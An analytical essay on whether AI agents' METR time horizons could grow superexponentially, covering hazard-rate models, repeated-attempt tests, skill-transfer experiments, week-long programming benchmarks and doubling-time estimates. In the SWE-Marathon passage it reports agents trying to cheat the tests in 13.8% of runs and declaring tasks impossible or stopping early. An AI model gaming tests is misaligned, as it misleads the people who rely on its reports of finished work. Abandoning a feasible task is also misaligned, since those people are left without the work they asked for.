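The difference matters because most forecasts depend on finite horizons. If horizons doubled every four months and growth became superexponential only at a thousand work-years, the change would come more than three years after the first AI with a one-work-year horizon, so it would not affect when that AI arrived. Kokotajlo's argument is compatible with superexponential growth starting that late or almost immediately. METR (2026) says there is a good argument that growth will eventually be superexponential,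 but little data on how superexponential it will be.

On the essay's hyperbolic curve, AI would overtake METR's testers at every task length in September 2026, or in April 2027, assuming people can succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks. Extending the trend in OpenAI's slopes alone gave about 2029. These dates come from the fitted trends rather than from the idea of an infinite horizon, and they refer to overtaking particular groups of people, real or assumed.

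To estimate when the trend in METR's own measure would bend upward, Kokotajlo needed the separate argument that longer tasks require few new skills. He assumed that AI systems learn skills at a constant rate and that tasks longer than perhaps a few years of work require no new ones. Horizons would then start to accelerate well before they reached that length. One reply was that long tasks may require higher levels of the same skills more than new ones, and an AI could keep improving at those long after passing human level. Another was that the skills needed for longer tasks may take longer to learn, because far fewer examples of such tasks exist to train on.

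## Do agents fail less often as a task goes on?

If an agent's risk of failure fell fast enough during a task, the agent would almost always finish once it got through the early hours, and its horizon could become infinite. In survival analysis, which statisticians also use to study the lifetimes of patients and machines, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. For AI agents, the unit is an hour of the task at a skilled human's pace, so the hazard rate doesn't depend on how fast the agent works.

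### A constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried the simplest assumption, which is that the hazard stays the same throughout a task. With a hazard of λ per hour, the chance of success on a task of t hours is

p(success) = exp(−λt)

If the hazard rate λ is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ, so a hazard of 0.1 per hour gives a horizon of 6.9 hours. Halving the hazard doubles the horizon, whatever its current length.

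Ord explains this by treating a task as a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent has to complete successfully. The formula gives the same answer however one divides the task, so six ten-minute pieces are equivalent to one hour-long piece. It also suggests that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

The same idea works with steps in place of hours. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that an agent gets each step right with the same probability p and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps at which it has an even chance of success is then

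n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as hyperbolic with respect to accuracy, not time. Cutting the error rate by a constant proportion each year makes the horizon grow only exponentially. If an AI company halves the error rate every year, for example, the horizon doubles every year, even though each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last. For the horizon to grow hyperbolically over time, accuracy would have to rise by the same number of percentage points each year. At half a point a year from 98%, the horizon would go from 34 steps to 46, 69 and 138, then become infinite in the fourth year, when accuracy reached 100%.

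Ord compared his curve with METR's by eye and found that it fitted some models better and others worse. He preferred his because it has one parameter instead of two. His curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Across models, METR found a ratio of roughly a fifth. Both ratios are modestly below the prediction, which means success fell more gradually with task length than a constant hazard implies.

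The gap was larger for people. With a constant hazard, the human testers' horizon of about an hour and a half would give them a 0.4% chance of success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at repairing failed subtasks, but pooling testers of different abilities would also flatten the curve, even if each had a constant hazard.

### How a falling hazard could bend the trend

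Suppose the hazard starts at λ and shrinks as the task goes on, so that after t hours it is λe^(−t/τ). After τ hours it has dropped to about 37% of its starting value. The total risk over even an endless task is then only λτ, and the chance of success levels off at exp(−λτ) instead of approaching zero. The 50% horizon is

h = −τ × ln(1 − ln 2 / (λτ))

which becomes infinite once λτ falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The table uses a τ of 10 hours. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has fitted this model to data from real agents.

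| Starting hazard per hour | 50% horizon, constant hazard (hours) | 50% horizon, falling hazard (hours) | 80% horizon, falling hazard (hours) | Success on an endless task, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 13.5% |
| 0.10 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 2.5 | 36.8% |
| 0.08 | 8.7 | 20 | 3.3 | 44.9% |
| 0.07 | 9.9 | 46 | 3.8 | 49.7% |
| 0.069 | 10.0 | infinite | 3.9 | 50.2% |

If developers halved the starting hazard every seven months, the 50% horizon would grow from 4.3 hours to infinity in about 11 months. This would be inherent superexponentiality, because developers would be reducing errors no faster than before.

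The agent would change much less than its 50% horizon. Between the last two rows, its chance of finishing an endless task rises by half a percentage point. Its 80% horizon stays finite and grows only about threefold over the whole table. If this process were under way, 50% horizons would be growing faster than 80% horizons. In METR's original data, the two grew at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days, but the best model then had a horizon of only an hour.

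Horizons can grow exponentially even if the hazard falls as a task goes on. If the hazard fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the time elapsed, the total risk would still grow without limit, so every horizon would be finite. Halving the hazard throughout the task would then multiply the horizon by four, whether it started at an hour or a year. If the hazard kept halving at regular intervals, horizons would therefore grow exponentially, with a shorter doubling time than under a constant hazard. (Ord's essay states that halving the hazard at every moment doubles all horizons however the hazard changes over the task, but this is true only if the hazard is constant.) For such steady cuts to produce superexponential growth, either the hazard must fall fast enough during a task for the chance of success to level off above zero, or the fall must become steeper as models improve.

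### Fitting a changing hazard

The Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis, allows the hazard to rise or fall:

p(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches the whole curve to longer or shorter tasks. The shape k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1.

Hamilton (2026) fitted this curve to METR's results to test an idea inspired by cancer research. Whales have about a thousand times as many cells as people but don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways to correct errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether larger AI models likewise become better at avoiding failure as tasks get longer. The shape was below 1 for people (about 0.37) and for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones).

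The next table shows what these values would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Shape k | Success at 1 hour | Success at 100 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.1% | 9 minutes |
| 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 31 seconds |
| 0.37 | 74% | 20% | 0.4 seconds |

A lower k makes the agent better at tasks longer than its horizon and worse at shorter ones. If k fell as models improved, 50% horizons would grow faster than 80% horizons. An agent with an 80% horizon of one hour has a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours when k is 1, 6.6 hours when k is 0.6 and 21 hours when k is 0.37. A steady fall in k towards the human value could therefore make METR's trend superexponential for a while.

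Hamilton found no sign of such a move. Larger and more capable models had a longer scale s, but k showed no correlation with model size. After METR released new data, Hamilton reran the analysis and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus had reached roughly the same scale as the human testers, while their k remained higher. Hamilton warns that the data are limited and that errors in the estimates of s and k are correlated, especially for early models that fail almost everything except the shortest tasks.

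These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model, and he noted that the values clustered around 0.6 and had changed little over the years. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human k, because it did very well at the 50% level and only moderately well at the 80% level. Its k was ordinary, which puzzled him, and he suspected noise.

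The Weibull curve and METR's own logistic curve fit METR's data about equally well. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. The curves are almost identical for success rates between 20% and 80%, but differ widely outside that range. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart by failures on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228. The same uncertainty affects tasks much longer than an agent's horizon, so neither curve reliably predicts how often today's agents would complete a month of work.

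The claim that the shape stays the same fits the newest models less well. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimates the slope of METR's curve for ten leading models in the expanded task set. For the seven models with horizons between 100 and 336 minutes, the slopes imply that the 50% horizon is 4.0 to 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon. For the three with longer horizons (GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2), it is 7.4 to 9.8 times as long. Weibull curves with the same ratios would have a k of 0.65 to 0.82 for the seven models and 0.50 to 0.57 for the other three.

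The argument for superexponential growth predicts a flattening curve, but three models are weak evidence for it. Zhao gives no margins of error for these slopes, and a few unexpected failures on easy tasks would also flatten them. Analysis choices also matter most for these models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

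### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Hamilton's and Ord's curves describe how agents' success differs between separate METR tasks, such as those that take an hour and those that take eight. Neither Hamilton nor Ord observed what happens during a task. A curve can therefore show a falling hazard even if the hazard never falls within any task.

A hypothetical agent faces equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. It has a constant hazard of 0.02 per hour on the easy tasks and 0.5 per hour on the hard ones.

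| Task length (hours) | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Both of two attempts succeed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 61% | 79% | 66% |
| 2 | 96% | 37% | 66% | 53% |
| 4 | 92% | 14% | 53% | 44% |
| 8 | 85% | 2% | 44% | 36% |
| 16 | 73% | 0% | 36% | 26% |

The agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so the average at those lengths reflects almost only the easy ones, on which its hazard was always low. As a result, the hazard calculated from the average falls from about 0.23 per hour over the first hour to 0.02 between the eighth and the sixteenth, as if the agent became ten times more reliable during a task.

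Statisticians call such differences between tasks heterogeneity. Ord raised the problem in a footnote to his 2025 essay, and Zhao has since worked out how serious it is. Any METR-style logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. It could also come from tasks with rising hazards, because a curve with slope β is compatible with every within-task shape k from β upward. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted k was 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's estimates for leading models, even though the hazard did not fall in any simulated task.

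Hamilton's shape parameters below 1 are therefore not evidence that agents become more reliable during a task. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the ambiguity would remain even if we knew the curve exactly. The human shape parameter of 0.37 has the same problem, and differences between testers make it worse.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated attempts at the same task provide information that the curve lacks. In the table above, the chance that two attempts both succeed equals the average success rate at twice the task length. At two hours, for example, both attempts succeed 53% of the time, which is also the average success rate at four hours. The two match because, when the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length adds as much risk of failure as making a second attempt.

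If the hazard falls during a task, the second half adds less risk than the first, so the task must be more than twice as long before one attempt is as risky as two attempts at the original length. If the hazard rises, the task reaches that risk before it is twice as long. Zhao shows that with a Weibull hazard the two curves are 1/k doublings apart, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as that mix is the same at every length. The hazard is therefore falling if the curves are more than one doubling apart and rising if they are less than one doubling apart.

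At one extreme, an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. Two attempts then succeed as often as one, and the distance is zero. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, which suggests that METR's data are fairly close to this extreme.

Zhao applied the test to METR's original release of 170 tasks and its expanded release of 228, using AI models that had attempted at least 60 tasks more than once. Across hundreds of combinations of models, task selections and weightings, no 95% interval for the distance lay entirely above one, so the test found no sign of a falling hazard in any model. Zhao calls this a failure to detect a fall, since many intervals included values on both sides of one.

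The results for the strongest models in the older release point to a rising hazard. Zhao estimated that five models had horizons of at least 100 minutes, and the intervals for all five lay below one.

| Model | Distance between the curves (doublings) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
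| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, requiring two successes instead of one was only as hard as making the task 18% longer, whereas with a constant hazard it would have been as hard as doubling the task's length. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's separate analysis of the same data, in which the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

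Attempts can also have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task. If METR starts several at once and a server fails, they may all fail together, and the hazard will wrongly appear to rise. The intervals in the table are therefore based only on comparisons between attempts from different batches. This doesn't remove problems that last from one batch to the next. Zhao also checked for correlation within batches, but in simulations the check missed an excess correlation of 0.1 at least 87% of the time.

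The newer data are less clear. When Zhao used all tasks and all pairs of attempts, nine of ten leading models had intervals below one. Only five models had enough attempts in separate batches for the stricter comparison, and three of those had intervals below one. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with human testers, none of the ten models had an interval below one. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the human times in this set come from an expert, because METR had too few valid successful attempts by testers.

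Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, which could explain part of the change, but the estimates also moved. Across all the models Zhao could analyse, the median distance was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with human-timed tasks and 0.98 with tasks whose times were estimated. Each group on its own was closer to a constant hazard than the combined data. Zhao could not identify the cause. One possibility is that the share of estimated times changes with task length, so combining the groups distorts the comparison. Random errors in human times are less likely to explain the low distances, because they would normally raise them.

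### Failures within a single task

Even a value reliably below one wouldn't prove that agents become more error-prone during a task. The test treats a two-hour task as if it were the first two hours of an eight-hour task, but METR never gives agents the same task at several lengths. Zhao therefore describes two ways to read the result.

An agent's mistakes may build on one another, so that its hazard really does rise. Sinha and colleagues found something like this in controlled experiments, where errors per step became more common as the task went on, though reasoning models largely avoided the problem. Alternatively, the difficulty of a task may grow faster than the time it takes a human. An agent would then go from almost certain success to almost certain failure over a narrow range of task lengths, and that range would differ from task to task. Its failures would depend mainly on which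 tasks it could do, and hardly at all on how far it had got.

The first reading counts against the falling-hazard example, which requires that agents already become less likely to fail the longer they work. Superexponential growth would still be possible, since future models might learn to repair their mistakes, and the hazard could then start to fall. If the second reading is right, researchers should study how quickly models become able to do tasks they now always fail, and whether longer tasks demand proportionally more skill, rather than the hazard.

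Researchers could separate the two readings by giving agents a 32-hour project with scored checkpoints after 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours of human work. If the hazard falls, agents that pass the 8-hour checkpoint should fail less often per hour after it than agents did before it. Running each agent many times on the same project would keep differences between projects from distorting the result. Zhao also suggests inserting errors to measure how often an agent repairs a mistake and how often a mistake leads to others.

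The experiment would have to include several generations of models to bear on superexponential growth. If the hazard fell equally steeply in old and new models, the doubling time could still be constant. The case for acceleration would be much stronger if the hazard fell more steeply in newer models on the same projects, or if newer models' success rates levelled off at the later checkpoints.

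## Do skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones?

The argument that longer tasks need less extra skill assumes that what an agent learns on short tasks also works on long ones. The usual claim, which Benjamin Todd makes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct errors well enough for multi-week tasks should be able to do multi-month ones too. Its ability to keep track of what it has done could carry over in the same way.

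### What a month requires that a day does not

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts a task as long if its outcome depends on remembering earlier work, keeping dependent parts consistent or recovering from mistakes over many interactions. Like METR, it does not define length by the amount of work. Repeated mistakes can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, so a high step count can be a sign of failure.

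Suppose an agent is building a booking system for a clinic. If the work takes a day, the agent can make a plan at the start and follow it. If it takes a month, the agent has to choose what to build first before it knows which parts will be difficult, and change the plan when it finds in week three that a decision from week one was wrong. Mistakes in a day's work often show up within minutes, when a test fails. But a badly chosen way of storing appointments may cause no trouble until the fourth week, when the agent has to find the cause and decide whether to redo three weeks of work. The record of a day's work may fit in the model's context, the text it can read at one time, but a month's record usually won't, so the agent has to keep notes and decide what to write down before it knows what will matter.

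One reader, who had recently come to reject the transfer claim, replied to Todd that the skills for multi-week tasks are not enough for multi-year ones. For example, a junior software developer who can build a major feature over several weeks with little supervision is not necessarily as good as a senior developer at planning and guiding a project of a million lines of code.

The objection shows convincingly that there is more to learn after the first few weeks, but growth can still be superexponential if that's true. Going from a three-week feature to a two-year project takes about five doublings. The junior could need to learn something new for every doubling, as long as each one required less learning than the one before. Becoming a senior developer may take a decade even if it requires few new skills, because people see how a two-year project turns out only once every two years.

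### Long sequences of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, to test whether models could keep carrying out steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

The first models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69.

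Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to find out why accuracy fell. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the longer text alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong answers into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained errors.

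With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning. Ignoring earlier answers keeps old mistakes out of a sum, but an agent midway through a month-long project has to build on its earlier work.

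Telling models to check their previous total at every turn helped less. The Gemma3 models did better at first, then filled their context with checks and did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Models can fail at noticing mistakes too, so self-checking does not automatically work on tasks of every length.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered without reasoning managed six at most. GPT-5's skill at this simple task therefore carried over to sequences thousands of steps long.

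Reasoning models can still become less reliable within one long answer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, without tools. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics called Pauli operators. In all 19 combinations of model and task, success fell faster with length than a constant error rate would imply. The length at which a model had an even chance ranged from 7 to 344 symbols, far below what its context could hold. (Each prompt contained ten problems, so the models wrote about ten times as much as these lengths suggest.)

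This is consistent with the result for reasoning models in the running-sum experiment. Sinha and colleagues tested whether wrong answers from earlier turns lead to more errors later, while Hou and colleagues tested whether longer answers have more errors per step. The results suggest that reasoning removes one source of growing error but leaves at least one other.

If longer answers have more errors per step, splitting a task should help even without any checking. Hou and colleagues tested this on the Pauli strings. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 50% chance of success at a length of about 80 when it did the whole string at once, 136 when it worked in two parts, and 155 in three. With three parts, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash split only 76% of problems correctly, and when every part was right, it combined them correctly only 76% of the time. *Staying on Task* (2026) likewise recommends small units of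 work, numbered inputs and saved checkpoints for long workflows. Pauli strings are unusually easy to split, though, because the parts hardly affect one another.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several skills separately within one long task. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, went through a ledger of 400 records, each with a code and two numbers. For every record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead of giving the sum. The table shows the model's errors over 20 runs.

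| Skill | Errors in the first 200 steps | Errors in the last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the records | 0 of 4,000 | 0 of 4,000 |
| Spotting a code from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Spotting a code from 150 steps earlier | none to spot | 20 of 80 |
| Spotting a code from 300 steps earlier | none to spot | 8 of 80 |
| Recognising that a code is new | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

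The model was no worse at spotting recent duplicates late in the task than early on, so that skill carried over without measurable loss. Most of the extra errors came from having to remember codes from much earlier and tell new codes apart from a long list of old ones, which the first half of the task could not require. A skill can therefore stay just as good and still be inadequate for a longer task. Distance alone does not explain the errors, since the model missed more duplicates at 150 steps than at 300. Larger models did much better. After step 173, the 32-billion-parameter version's rate of first duplicate errors was about 28 times lower than the 8-billion version's, though this estimate rests on only two errors by the larger model.

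The perfect counting was fragile. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval added ten to the count in the model's history, and the model carried on from the wrong number in every run. Stating the correct count before each record corrected the count within two steps. In a 200-step test with irrelevant text, the same reminder prevented every counting error, while 15 of 20 runs went wrong without it. With only a single reminder after the first error, the count stayed correct to the end in just 4 of 15 runs. Serval's software supplied the true count, whereas an agent on a real project has to write its own notes and may copy a mistake into them.

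An agent with tools could do all of these tasks with a few lines of code, so the lengths at which models failed are weak evidence of how long a project they can handle. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks. The experiments are more useful for identifying what can go wrong as work gets longer, such as models repeating their own errors or losing track of old information.

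### Mistakes in more realistic tasks

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures resembled it on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which tests online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Sinha and colleagues caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

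*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used several language models as judges to classify 6,967 mistakes in failed software and computer-use runs. Agents rarely caught and undid their first mistake, although about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point and went wrong gradually. These figures don't measure how often agents correct themselves overall, because a run in which an agent repairs its first mistake is more likely to succeed and so be excluded from the sample. But they show that weak error correction already causes some runs on existing benchmarks to fail. The transfer claim applies to agents that have learned to correct errors, and current agents may not have learned this well enough to test it.

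Comparing short and long tasks can't settle the question either. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks and found that their success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but it notes that the longer tasks may also have required more searching or had stricter safety rules.

Even if skills carried over without loss, horizons would not necessarily grow superexponentially. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tracks agents through multi-segment command-line tasks. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, so their chances of passing six in a row were 47% and 16%. If Claude still passed 88% of segments on longer tasks, its skill would have carried over perfectly, but its hazard per segment would be constant, which fits exponential growth. For growth to be superexponential,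 agents would have to become more reliable as tasks get longer, for instance by repairing more of their mistakes as they learn how a project works.

### Training that starts with short problems

Developers can also train models on long tasks built from short ones. *h1* (2025) describes a method that links short problems into chains and uses reinforcement learning to train a model first on short chains, then on longer ones. The early stages of training mainly improve the model's accuracy on single problems, and the later stages improve its ability to handle problems that depend on earlier answers.

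This result supports part of the transfer claim. The trained models also improved on harder problems that weren't built as chains, so some of what they learned carried over. But skill on short problems did not fully carry over, since success on long chains depended on more than accuracy on single problems. The result also doesn't show how far a model trained only on short chains would get, because the training included longer ones.

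The method may matter more for the supply of training data. According to *h1*, training time grows exponentially with the length of the chains if training uses only the longest ones, but only polynomially if it starts with short ones. If chains of short problems can teach what long projects require, developers would need fewer real examples of long projects. But such chains might not teach an agent to discover weeks later that apparently finished work was wrong, as it has to with the clinic's badly stored appointments.

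### Programming projects that take people weeks

Researchers have begun to test agents directly on work that takes people weeks. For *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 tasks that they estimated would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or a clone of the chat program Slack. They tested 13 combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and ran each five times on every task. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

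Agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, declared the task impossible or stopped too early, and they tried to cheat the tests in 13.8% of runs. These are failures of planning and error correction, the skills that are supposed to carry over. But the low scores don't show a sudden breakdown on long tasks, because METR's curve also predicts low success rates on tasks far beyond an agent's horizon. With the average slope of 0.86 from Hilton's comparison, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 31% of 40-hour tasks and 6% of 400-hour tasks. The agents also had only two to ten hours per task, which may have lowered their scores.

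With more time and a clearer target, agents have done better. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents have to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, at a cost of $251. It took 14 hours, longer than any task in *SWE-Marathon* allowed. Epoch AI believes the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so strictly they did not solve the task. On one of the largest programs, an AI worked for 19 days without human help.

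Skill on small programs carried over only partly to larger ones. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives overall solve rates at launch of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All the models reliably rebuilt small programs, such as one that generates identification codes, but none fully rebuilt any of the largest. Failed attempts still typically passed at least 90% of the tests, so solve rates, which count only perfect scores, understate what the agents achieved.

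The models may have seen the original code during training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to remember. So memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

A bigger difference from ordinary projects is that agents can always check their work against the right answer. Epoch AI explains that they can run the original program, read its documentation and test their own version at any time. In the replies to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR researcher said that the tasks had turned out to be less like those in METR's current set, and that models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark while it was still in development. Rebuilding gotree shows that an agent can carry out work that takes people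 weeks when it can quickly check each part. The agent never had to decide what the software should do or discover that the goal was mistaken, and those skills are much of what a junior developer still has to learn before leading a large project.

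## Measured horizons and their doubling times

If doublings are getting easier, or if AI is already speeding up AI research, METR's measurements should show doubling times shrinking. They appear to, with an average doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. But the 89-day figure depends on a few models near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, and METR changed both the tasks and the fitting procedure in early 2026.

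### From minutes to hours

The table shows 50% horizons on METR's expanded set of 228 tasks for some leading models since 2023. METR published the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| GPT-4 (November version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | before |
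| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range | after |

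METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so they mostly show how much a result depends on which tasks happen to be in the set. Expanding the set lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The interval was wide again for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and advises against taking the 12-hour figure literally. Cotra attributes the uncertainty to a shortage of long tasks with measured lengths.

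METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. An increase from 12 hours to 16 is less than half a doubling, but the true increase could be larger, so we can infer almost nothing about the pace of growth after February.

### Doubling times by window

METR's January release gives doubling times for three starting dates, on both the original and the expanded set of tasks.

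| Models released since | Original 170 tasks | Expanded 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR gave 95% intervals for only three of these figures. It did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the expanded set, so the trend since 2019 uses their old horizons in both columns.

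The three windows overlap, which hides how unevenly horizons grew, but comparing pairs of models gives a rough doubling time for each period. Between GPT-2, with its two-second horizon in 2019, and GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon doubled about every 220 days. It then barely grew for 14 months, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only about five minutes. From GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet it doubled about every 80 days, and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 about every 97 days. The window that starts in 2024 skips most of the 14 months of slow growth that the 2023 window includes, which probably explains much of the difference between their doubling times of 89 and 131 days.

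A shorter window also holds fewer models, so each one has more influence on the slope. METR's first report suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate rested on only six data points. Even the January 2026 release covered just 14 models on the expanded set. The newest model matters most because it sits at the end of the line, where an error changes the slope more than it would in the middle.

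The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR switched to the expanded set, its estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower horizons at the start and higher ones at the end make growth look faster, so the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were largely the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and considers the new set better overall. But the apparent acceleration between METR's 2025 and 2026 figures came mainly from the change in tasks.

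### The March correction and other ways to fit the data

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure made every model's success curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the set, so its 50% horizon depends on how far the curve extends before it falls to one half, and a flatter curve gives a longer horizon. For weak models, which fail most tasks, the effect is the opposite. The mistake therefore raised the newest horizons and tended to lower the oldest, which exaggerated the growth between them.

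The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. This has little effect on the average doubling time since GPT-4, because it is spread over about eight doublings. If Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had been corrected from 15 hours to 12, that average would have risen from 132 days to 138. The average since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out less than a year before Opus 4.6, would have risen from 89 days to 97.

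METR's own fits changed by a similar amount. akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's doubling time since 2023 as 122.6 days on 20 February (interval 99.6 to 149.1). Poleg's chart, which uses METR's results up to April, gives about 129 days since 2023 and 188 overall. The correction may not account for the whole change, because METR also added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April.

Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note on the correction, also tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. In one test, Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than its actual performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and without them it could drop more steeply.

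Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including Weibull curves and rolling averages. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. METR's usual curve, modified so that all models share one slope, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR estimates a separate slope for each model, which apparently adds more noise than information.

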